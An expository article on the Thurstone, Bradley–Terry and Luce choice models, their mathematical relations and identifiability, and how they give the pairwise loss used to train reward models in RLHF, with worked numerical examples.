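# Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce choice models in reward modeling

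## How Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce turned comparisons into scores

Reward modeling is the stage of training a language model that turns human judgments into scores. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical model of choice converts many of these picks into a score for each response, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the first of the choice models used for this in 1927, and his examples included judging the quality of handwriting. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952 for taste tests, and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce followed in 1959 with an axiom about how individuals choose from a set of options.

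By the 1950s, food scientists knew that asking people for scores directly can give unreliable results. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described tasting panels in which one member used the whole scale while another used only part of it, or in which two members used ranges of similar size around different averages. He also quoted two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who used the term "rubber yardstick" for the way a wide difference between two samples' average scores would shrink when a third, better sample was presented with them. A taster who compares two samples doesn't need a scale and only has to decide which is better. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, adds that people find comparing pairs easier than ranking a whole list, and that a direct comparison can separate two objects that the same person would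 have put in the same like-or-dislike category.

A single pick doesn't show how much better the winner is. The choice models estimate this from how often each option is picked. If people pick A over B nearly every time, A scores far higher, and if they split evenly, the two score the same. Some language model developers use rating tools that also record strength of preference (an eight-point scale, for Anthropic's early Claude models). But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, almost everyone reduces the answers to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

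The procedure that uses these data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model under training, called the policy, receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the comparisons, so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for any response, including the vast majority that no rater will ever see. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed hard enough, this can produce strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen starting model, the reference policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution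 is from another.)

### Thurstone's fluctuating judgments

Thurstone came to the problem as a teacher. In the classic exercise for measuring sensation, students lifted two weights and said which was heavier. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* (1959) that he found it more interesting to ask which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offenses was more serious. The answers gave him a table of proportions, and it took him many months to develop a theory that could reconstruct any entry erased from it.

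Thurstone's theory starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions may reach different verdicts. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each look at a specimen produces a "discriminal process", an inner response that registers some degree of excellence and varies from one look to the next. He left open whether this process is psychical, neural or chemical. The most common response to a specimen is its scale value, $\mu$, and the standard deviation around it is its discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$.

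When somebody compares specimens 1 and 2, each sets off one such response, and the person picks the specimen with the higher one. Both responses are normally distributed, so their difference is normal too, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and a variance that depends on both dispersions and on the correlation $\rho$ between the two fluctuations. The probability that 1 wins is the probability that this difference comes out positive:

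$$P(1 \succ 2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone wrote the same relation the other way round, since he had the proportions and wanted the scale values:

$$\mu_1-\mu_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion converted to standard deviations, so an even split gives 0, 75% gives 0.674, and 90% gives 1.28. Economists later called this a random utility model. Each option has a latent utility (an unobserved number), chance adds noise to it, and the person chooses the option with the highest total.

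The correlation $\rho$ is positive when a judge's generous mood makes both specimens seem better, and negative when one fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse. Nobody can estimate a separate $\rho$ for every pair, because each pair supplies only one equation and adds one unknown, on top of the scale values and dispersions. If $\rho$ is constant, $n$ specimens leave $2n-1$ unknowns (one specimen supplies the zero point and the unit) and $n(n-1)/2$ equations, so the problem first becomes soluble at five specimens, with nine unknowns and ten equations. Even with a constant $\rho$, the arithmetic for a long scale was close to prohibitive in 1927, so Thurstone set out five cases, each simpler than the last or wider in its use.

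| Case | Who judges | What it adds | The law becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times per pair | $\rho$ constant across pairs | The full equation |
| II | A group, each member once per pair | Perceived values are normal across the group | The full equation |
| III | Either | $\rho=0$ | $\mu_1-\mu_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ |
| IV | Either | Dispersions differ only a little | $\mu_1-\mu_2\approx 0.707\,x_{12}(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ |
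| V | Either | All dispersions equal (and set to 1) | $\mu_1-\mu_2=1.4142\,x_{12}$ |

"The Thurstone model" now usually means Case V. Thurstone considered Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" but expected Case IV to be more useful, and he wrote that the equal-dispersion assumption "should not be made without experimental test."

His reason is easiest to see in a companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens of increasing ambiguity, with dispersions of 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. B is one unit above A on the scale, and C is 1.5 units above B. Judges will prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, although the second gap is 50% larger. Applying Case V to these proportions would give two equal gaps. Lifted weights probably avoid this problem because the cylinders all look alike. Thurstone doubted that English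 compositions would, and they are the closest thing in his articles to a chatbot's answers.

Case II needs the most attention here because it covers data from many raters. For a single observer, Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of specimens that makes that person's fluctuations normal, so he did not count the normal distribution as an assumption. Experiments would have to show whether one spacing worked for all the specimens at once. This definition does not carry over to a group. When each member judges a pair once, the proportion who choose one specimen over the other reflects differences between people as well as fluctuations within each person, and the distribution of what the group sees in a specimen need not be normal. Thurstone was willing to treat it as normal for practical purposes, provided that the judges did not fall into camps with "prejudices for or against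 particular elements" of what they were judging.

By the time of *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone had come to think that the assumption of a normal distribution across people was almost certainly false for some kinds of thing, such as artichokes, oysters and corn bread. Oysters, for example, divide people into many who love them and many who can't stand them. The newer method he was then working on assumed normal error only within one person's repeated judgments. The distribution across people could be normal, skewed or even bimodal, depending on the data. This method required repeated judgments from each person, which few collections of ratings contain.

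### Bradley and Terry, and Zermelo before them

Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, arrived at the second model, which has no inner responses, through chess, in an article variously dated 1928 and 1929. Counting wins ranks players well enough when everyone has played everyone else equally often. It becomes unreliable, as Zermelo explained in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001), when a tournament stops early and some players have played more games than others. A player with six wins against weak opponents may be worse than one with four against strong opponents.

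Zermelo gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of beating an opponent equal to the player's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. He then estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the actual results most probable. He applied the method to the New York masters' tournament of 1924. Almost nobody noticed the article, and Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, found no citation of it in the paired-comparison literature before 1955. The researchers who rebuilt the field in the early 1950s seem not to have known of it.

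Bradley and Terry were among them. They wanted to compare foods for which "no natural measuring scale is available", as Bradley (1982) put it in *Paired Comparisons*, and their starting point was modest. With only two samples, the two probabilities of being the preferred one add up to 1 and can serve as measures of "worth". They extended this to any number of samples by giving each sample $i$ a positive worth $w_i$ and setting

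$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

Bradley called the step heuristic. Doubling every worth changes none of the probabilities, so the total is arbitrary, and Bradley and Terry fixed it at 1. The same model in logarithms, with $\lambda_i=\ln w_i$, reads

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)}=\lambda_i-\lambda_j,\qquad P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}$$

Reward models use this form, in which the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores. In Thurstone's Case V, the difference between two scale values also fixes the probability, but the link function, the curve that turns the difference into a probability, is normal instead of logistic. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a 2000 note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommended the logarithms for any judgment about how far apart two samples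 are. Lambert's formula for reward models is the same, with $r(x,y)$ in place of $\lambda$.

The model determines all $t(t-1)/2$ preference probabilities among $t$ samples from $t-1$ free numbers, instead of treating each probability as a separate parameter. Bradley applied it to a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgments in all, in which nobody had compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. They also fit the comparisons that tasters did make. For example, tasters had preferred version 1 to version 2 on 28 occasions, and the model's figure was 24. A formal test of fit gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model.

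From fairly wide experience of this kind, he reported that the model usually fits well in food technology and consumer testing. When it failed, he often found that one or more of the samples had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgments whenever such a sample was in the pair. In that case, a single score per sample is not enough to describe the judgments.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 article also included a small example in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. With the two judges pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a test for any difference between diets found almost no evidence of one (a chi-square statistic of 1.07 on two degrees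 of freedom). The test for disagreement between the judges gave about 8.50 on two degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that large in roughly one in seventy such experiments. The pooled worths put diet 2 ahead at 0.43, but the first judge had diets 2 and 3 exactly level and the second put diet 1 first. Thirty comparisons are not many, but the pooled worths clearly match neither judge's preferences.

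### Luce's axiom about sets

Thurstone measured perceived amounts of an attribute, and Bradley and Terry measured the worth of treatments in an experiment. Luce took the choice probabilities of an individual as the raw material and considered what would have to be true of them, across menus of different sizes, for a scale of values to exist at all. His condition relates a full menu $T$ to any smaller menu $S$ drawn from it:

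$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_T(k)}$$

Under the axiom, the probabilities for a smaller menu come from dropping the missing options from the larger menu and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. If a diner orders fish 50% of the time, pasta 30% and soup 20%, then on a day without soup the axiom predicts fish with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and pasta with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Soup's 20% is split between fish and pasta in proportion to their original shares.

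The odds of fish against pasta are 5 to 3 on both days. This is an example of Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Economists and voting theorists use the same phrase for several other conditions, but only Luce's is relevant to reward models fitted with these formulas.

Scores follow from the axiom in a couple of lines, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out the proof. Let the weight of each option be its probability on the full menu times any positive constant, $w_i=\kappa\,p_T(i)$. Substitute that into the axiom, and the constant cancels:

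$$p_S(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{k\in S}w_k}$$

The weights are unique up to that constant, so they are on a ratio scale, like lengths in inches or centimeters. An option with twice the weight of another has odds of 2 to 1 of being chosen over it in a direct choice. For a menu of two options, the formula is exactly Bradley and Terry's. Luce derived it from a statement about behavior, whereas they had adopted it as a convenient extension of the two-sample case. His formula also covers menus of any size.

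Extending the axiom beyond pairs is risky because a person's choices between pairs can fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly while the same person's choices among three options violate the axiom, and no amount of pairwise data will reveal the violation. Luce had reservations from the beginning. He argued for the axiom by imagining someone who first narrows the menu to a subset and then chooses within it. For simple decisions, he held that the final probabilities should not depend on which subset came first. For complex decisions, Hamilton and colleagues report, he expected the intermediate grouping to matter. According to a tribute to him on Decision Science News, he wanted a very simple theory with testable consequences and never put the axiom forward as the correct theory of choice. He knowingly left out similarity between the options, which is central to the economists' later example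 of a red bus and a blue bus.

### The same comparisons under each model

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, but nobody has compared A with C.

Under Case V, a proportion of 75% corresponds to $x=0.6745$, and multiplying by 1.4142 gives a gap of 0.954 between A and B and the same between B and C. A is therefore 1.908 above C. Dividing that by 1.4142 gives 1.349, which on the normal curve means A should beat C about 91% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so each gap is $\ln 3$, or 1.099. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The weights of A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1. Luce's model gives the same probabilities for pairs as Bradley–Terry. It also predicts that people offered all three responses at once will choose A with probability 9/13 (69%), B with 3/13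 (23%) and C with 1/13 (8%).

Choosing a normal rather than a logistic curve changes the predicted rate at which A beats C by one percentage point. The other assumptions can change it much more. If we keep Thurstone's normal curve and uncorrelated fluctuations but B is an ambiguous response, with twice the dispersion of A and C, the two 75% figures imply gaps of 1.508 each, and A should beat C 98% of the time. If B has half their dispersion, the prediction falls to 86%. The estimated distance between A and C therefore depends on how ambiguous B is.

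The models' predictions can be even further off when raters disagree with each other. Suppose each rater has a fixed ranking of the three responses and never wavers. Half rank A over B over C, a quarter rank C over A over B, and a quarter rank B over C over A. Then 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, as before, but the group splits evenly between A and C, where the models predict at least 90% for A. If the two minorities instead rank A over C over B and B over A over C, the first two figures stay at 75%, but everyone prefers A to C. The two 75% figures are therefore compatible with anywhere from 50% to 100% of the group preferring A to C. Both models predict about 90% because they treat disagreement between people as if it were one person's wavering.

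A developer who fits a reward model with one of these formulas makes three assumptions. The first is that each response has a single latent utility, which is enough to account for every comparison it enters. The second is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that weights learned from pairs stay valid when more responses compete. The third is that raters share the same preferences and differ only in their random errors.

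## When the three models agree and what pairwise data can identify

Case V and Bradley–Terry agree about as closely on most pairs as they did on A and C in the example above. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that Case V and the choice axiom make almost identical predictions for pairs. The predictions differ mainly when one response almost always wins. If five responses are ranked and each beats the next 75% of the time, the last should beat the first about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 287 under Case V.

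Luce knew that his axiom, applied to pairs, amounts to a Thurstone model in which the *difference* between two noise terms is logistic. He didn't know what noise on each option would produce such a difference, or whether any noise would reproduce his axiom for larger menus. Holman and Marley found a distribution that does both.

### From Gumbel noise to Luce's formula

Let $u_i$ be the utility of option $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ its noise. Holman and Marley drew each noise term independently from the distribution

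$$P(\varepsilon\le x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$$

Yellott calls this the double exponential distribution, but most people now call it the Gumbel distribution. Its tail is longer towards high values, and statisticians know it best as a limiting distribution for the largest of many random draws.

Write $w_i=e^{u_i}$ for the weight of option $i$. The probability that option $j$'s total is no higher than some level $t$ is

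$$P(u_j+\varepsilon_j\le t)=\exp(-e^{-(t-u_j)})=\exp(-w_je^{-t})$$

Differentiating this for option $i$ gives the probability density of its total at $t$, which is $w_ie^{-t}\exp(-w_ie^{-t})$. For $i$ to win with a total of $t$, every other option must fall below $t$. The noise terms are independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. With $W$ for the sum of all the weights on the menu, the density of "option $i$ wins with a total of $t$" is

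$$w_i e^{-t}\exp(-We^{-t})$$

It remains to add this up over every possible $t$. Substituting $s=e^{-t}$ turns the sum into an easy integral:

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-Ws}\,ds=\frac{w_i}{W}$$

This is Luce's formula for a menu of any size. In effect, Yellott's version of the proof gives each option an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time with mean $1/w_i$. The person takes the option whose clock rings first. An option with twice the weight has half the average wait.

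For two options, dividing top and bottom by $w_i$ gives

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

which is Bradley–Terry. The same line shows that the difference of two Gumbel variables is logistic. Option $i$ wins exactly when $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i$ is smaller than $u_i-u_j$, so the formula gives the probability that the difference falls below any chosen number, and that probability follows the logistic curve. Bradley–Terry and Luce are therefore the same random utility model applied to menus of different sizes, and Case V is the model with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise.

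### McFadden's conditional logit

In 1964 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, had data on the freeway routes that California's transportation department had chosen and wanted to study how the department made decisions. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in *Biographical*, a note for the Nobel Foundation, that he built her a statistical model based on Luce's axiom, then drew on Thurstone and the economist Jacob Marschak to connect it with the economic theory of choice.

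The result was the conditional logit, also called multinomial logit. McFadden made utility a function of measured attributes. If $z_i$ lists the attributes of option $i$ (cost, travel time and so on) and $\beta$ lists how much each one counts, then

$$P(i\text{ from }S)=\frac{\exp(\beta\cdot z_i)}{\sum_{k\in S}\exp(\beta\cdot z_k)}$$

The analyst estimates $\beta$ instead of a separate score for each option, and can then predict choices that include an option nobody has tried. McFadden used this to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. In Access Magazine he reported a forecast of 6.3% of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that his team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take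 the bus. The second error is the kind that IIA would cause if the train drew more of its riders from buses than from cars, though McFadden does not give that explanation.

Thurstone imagined one person whose inner responses fluctuate. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that this is formally the same as drawing a new person for each choice from a population whose members have fixed but differing utilities. Economists could accept the population version because each person in it consistently maximizes a fixed utility. Block and Marschak had proved in 1960 that every Luce model has some random utility model behind it, but they did not construct one, which the Gumbel derivation does.

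The equivalence also means that a choice probability alone doesn't show whether raters waver in their own judgments or disagree with one another. Telling these apart requires repeated judgments from each person, as in Thurstone's later method.

### Yellott's theorem

Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel noise is sufficient for the choice axiom. Yellott asked whether it is necessary. He considered every model in which an option's total is its utility plus independent noise, with all the noise terms drawn from one common distribution. His only other requirement was that the probability of preferring an option rise smoothly and strictly with its advantage in utility. Within this class he reached two results:

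- For pairs, the Gumbel distribution is not the only one that reproduces the choice axiom.
- For experiments that cover three or more options, with choices from every pair and from the larger menus, it is the only one.

Adams and Messick had already proved in 1957 that a model of this class matches the axiom on pairs if and only if the noise differences are logistic. The simplest alternative to the Gumbel distribution is its mirror image, which has its long tail towards low values, since reversing the sign of both noise terms leaves their difference logistic. Yellott also cites a distribution, constructed by the statistician Laha in 1964, that gives logistic differences but is neither the Gumbel nor its mirror image. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott concedes that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it.

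In this example, responses A, B and C have weights of 9, 3 and 1. In the alarm-clock version with mirrored noise, their clocks have average waits of 9, 3 and 1, and the person chooses the option whose clock rings *last*. The table gives the predictions under ordinary and mirrored Gumbel noise, and under Case V with the scores fitted earlier.

| Noise | A over B | B over C | A over C | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
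|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 75% | 75% | 90% | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Mirrored Gumbel | 75% | 75% | 90% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Normal (Case V) | 75% | 75% | 91% | 71% | 23% | 5% |

The first two rows agree exactly on every pair, and would for any number of responses and any weights. But when all three responses compete, mirrored noise gives C little more than half the share that Luce's formula does. B is three times as likely as C to win a direct comparison, but under mirrored noise it is more than five times as likely to be chosen from all three. The second row therefore violates IIA, which holds in the first. Even with unlimited pairwise data, a developer could not tell which of the two rows described the raters.

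Yellott shows that no other noise distribution in his class gives the same pairwise predictions as the normal noise of Case V, so enough comparisons would in principle distinguish Case V from Bradley–Terry. Those comparisons would determine the choice probabilities for larger menus only if the independence assumption also held.

Yellott writes that without that assumption, when the noise terms may be correlated, there is no hope of identifying their distribution from choices. Suppose half of a group ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal scores, and Luce's formula predicts that each response will be the favorite of a third of the group. But B is nobody's favorite. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a related objection in 1960, about options that people see as similar.

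A separate result gives some reason to prefer the Gumbel distribution anyway. Yellott imagines someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing one from $k$ identical cups of coffee, $k$ of tea and $k$ glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Within Yellott's class of models, it does so for every menu and every $k$ only if the noise is Gumbel. The largest of $k$ Gumbel draws is distributed like a single Gumbel draw shifted upwards by $\ln k$, and this shift doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for all three drinks. The largest of $k$ normal draws varies less and less as $k$ grows, so the probability of choosing the favorite drink would approach 1.

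The condition is weaker than Luce's axiom and easier to accept, but pairwise judgments cannot confirm it because it concerns menus with more than two options. It also applies only when every option has the same number of copies, whereas ten responses sampled from a language model may well include six near-copies of one answer and a single copy of another.

Luce proved that if people use the same noisy totals to pick the best of three options and to pick the worst, the two kinds of choice cannot both satisfy his axiom unless all three options are equally good. Yellott's theorem explains why. Picking the lowest total is the same as picking the highest after reversing the sign of every total, and Gumbel noise with its sign reversed is no longer Gumbel.

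Choices from three options are enough to identify the Gumbel noise in Luce's model, but choices from pairs alone are not. Yellott suspected that three options would also be enough for other noise distributions, but he later found counterexamples. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends these by showing that, for any number $n$, there are two models with different kinds of noise that give the same choice probabilities on all menus of up to $n$ options but different probabilities once there are $n+1$.

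In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) make the same point without assuming a noise distribution. The choice axiom (IIA) is vacuous for binary choices because it relates choices from a menu to choices from its smaller menus, and a pair's only smaller menus are single items. Testing the axiom doesn't require every possible menu, since one larger menu added to the right pairs would be enough. Suppose raters have compared each of A, B and C with a fourth response D, and have also picked a favorite from A, B and C together. If A does better than B against D but B is chosen more often than A from the three, Luce's formula cannot be right.

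### What the scores mean

If Bradley–Terry holds for the pairs, the probabilities determine the differences between utilities but not their level. The total of the worths is arbitrary, and because utilities are the logarithms of worths, adding the same constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians usually fix the level by making the utilities sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes.

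In reward modeling, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. If a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 2 to a bug fix, the poem isn't necessarily the better response.

The unit of utility is also a convention. Doubling all the utilities and all the noise leaves every choice unchanged, so the data can't determine their scales separately, and the analyst sets the unit by assuming a size for the noise. With standard Gumbel noise, a utility gap of 1 means odds of $e$ to 1, or a 73% chance of preferring the better response. The two gaps found earlier for a 75% preference, 1.099 and 0.954, can't be compared directly because they are based on different noise sizes.

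This affects comparisons of scores between groups of raters. Suppose two groups have identical utilities, but the second judges hastily and has twice as much noise. Two responses that are 1 unit apart for the first group will appear 0.5 apart for the second, which will prefer the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%. A small fitted gap can mean the responses are nearly equal in quality, or that the raters had trouble seeing the difference.

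### Why comparisons must connect

Pairwise data can't identify even the differences between scores if the comparisons don't link the items. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains two ways the estimates can fail, both of which Lester Ford identified in 1957.

Pairwise data can fail to determine the items' weights in two ways. In the first, the items fall into two groups and nobody has compared an item from one group with an item from the other. Each group then has its own arbitrary constant, so there is no basis for ranking items from different groups against each other. In the second, the groups have been compared, but one group won every comparison with the other. Doubling the winning group's weights then always makes the data more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Adding a single comparison between two unconnected groups therefore replaces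 the first failure with the second.

The simplest case is a response that always wins. Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. A utility gap of 2 gives this outcome a probability of 28%, a gap of 4 gives it 83%, and a gap of 6 gives it 98%. No finite gap is best, so a fitting algorithm will keep pushing the scores apart until something stops it. A and B could still be fairly close in quality. If A's true win rate were 80%, it would win all ten about one time in nine.

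Ford's condition rules out both failures. It requires that, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. When the condition fails, Fang and colleagues suggest a penalty on large scores, or a prior distribution, which has much the same effect. Either one guarantees finite scores, but the strength of the penalty then determines how far A is above B.

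A typical preference dataset for language models would fail Ford's condition badly if every response had its own free score. Many responses appear in only one comparison, so they have only a win or only a loss, and most pairs have no link to the rest. Reward models avoid this problem as McFadden did, by computing the score from features of the response, so that a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. The links between separate comparisons then depend on how the network represents similarity, which the raters never judged.

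### Testing the model with pairs alone

Pairwise data can't test IIA, but they can show that Bradley–Terry is wrong about the pairs themselves. For any three items, the model implies

$$p(a,b)\,p(b,c)\,p(c,a)=p(b,a)\,p(c,b)\,p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$. Luce and Patrick Suppes called this the product rule in 1965. Hamilton and colleagues describe it in terms of cycles. Suppose a rater judges each of the three pairs once, independently. The rater may go round in a circle, preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, or may go round in the opposite direction. Under Bradley–Terry, the two circles are equally likely.

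If A beats B with probability 0.75, B beats C with probability 0.75 and A beats C with probability 0.90, the left side is $0.75\times0.75\times0.10=0.05625$ and the right side is $0.25\times0.25\times0.90=0.05625$, so the rule holds. If A beats C with probability 0.91 instead, the left side falls to 0.0506 and the right side rises to 0.0569. The rule then fails, so no three Bradley–Terry scores can produce these probabilities.

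Rearranging the product rule shows that the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Here the product is $3\times3=9$, which matches a probability of 0.90, while 0.91 means odds of about 10.1. I. J. Good had used this condition in 1955 to derive the Bradley–Terry model. Any item can serve as a reference, with each item's weight defined as its odds of beating that reference. If odds multiply along every chain, the odds between any two items are the ratio of their weights. When data exist for every pair, the product rule for all triples is therefore both necessary and sufficient for Bradley–Terry.

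A developer with real judgments has only estimates of these probabilities. Separating 0.91 from 0.90 by two standard errors would take about 6,500 comparisons of each of the three pairs, far more than anyone collects for three chatbot answers. The failure would also hardly matter here, because Case V predicts almost exactly 0.91 from two steps of 75%, so replacing the logistic link with the normal one would repair the fit.

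When some pairs are missing, the rule may be untestable. If raters have compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, any two probabilities fit the model perfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend the rule to incomplete data by requiring the two products to match around every closed loop of overlapping menus. Without such loops, the model can still be fitted to obtain scores, but the data can't show whether the model is wrong.

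Two weaker conditions don't depend on the exact shape of the link function. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if $a$ beats $b$ at least half the time and $b$ beats $c$ at least half the time, then $a$ beats $c$ at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that $a$ beat $c$ at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities:

$$p(a,c)\ge\max\{p(a,b),\,p(b,c)\}$$

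If A is preferred to B 75% of the time and B is preferred to C 75% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires that A be preferred to C at least 50% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 75%, and Bradley–Terry requires exactly 90%.

Any model that passes a difference of utilities through one increasing, symmetric link function satisfies the strong condition. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of two nonnegative gaps, so it is at least as large as either of them, and an increasing link gives it a probability at least as high. A violation therefore rules out every such link, including the logistic and normal curves. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time but are evenly split between A and C, none of these links can fit the data. Circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, also violate the weak condition, and no ranking of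 the three options agrees with the majority on every pair.

Responses can violate the strong condition even if each has a single utility, because the noise may be unequal. With normal noise, for example, A, B and C could have utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0. If A is ambiguous, with a noise standard deviation of 3, and B and C are clear, with standard deviations of 0.5, then A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 64% of the time. Thurstone's full equation allows this pattern, but Case V and Bradley–Terry do not.

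## How the choice model became the loss of a reward model

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, as Zermelo did with his ratings of chess players. He estimated a separate rating for each player, but a reward model computes the scores of all responses with a neural network $r_\theta(x,y)$, so training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$.

### From likelihood to loss

Suppose raters have judged $n$ pairs of responses. Write $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the gap between their scores. Under Bradley–Terry, the verdict that the rater actually reached had a probability of

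$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of $n$ such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, which is the usual convention in machine learning. The result is the standard loss function of reward modeling:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

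A single comparison adds $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ to the loss, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

The gradient of one comparison's loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite verdict. It is 0.05 when the winner is 3 points ahead and 0.95 when it is 3 points behind, so surprising verdicts cause most of the change.

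A toy reward model has two parameters. One, currently 0.2, multiplies correctness (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The other, currently 0.5, multiplies length in hundreds of words. A rater prefers a correct answer of 100 words, which scores 0.7, to a wrong answer of 300 words, which scores 1.5. The preferred answer's score minus the other's is $-0.8$, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17.

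The winner has 1 more unit of correctness than the loser and 2 fewer units of length. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters therefore change by $0.1\times0.69\times(1,-2)$, to 0.269 and 0.362.

| Response | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words (the winner) | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, 300 words (the loser) | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Correct, 200 words (not compared) | 1.20 | 0.99 |

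The winner's score went down, but the update still reduced the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, which shrank from $-0.80$ to $-0.46$. The verdict now has a probability of 39%. The update also raised the correct 200-word answer's chance of beating the wrong one from 43% to 48%, although nobody had judged that 200-word answer.

### Preference learning and web search in 2005

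Two papers at a 2005 machine learning conference in Bonn already used losses of this kind. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) gave each item an unobserved value with normal noise, as in Thurstone's Case V, and used the negative logarithm of the resulting probability as the loss. The values came from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar items tend to have similar values. This approach provides a measure of uncertainty for each prediction, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, so twice as many items take about eight times as long.

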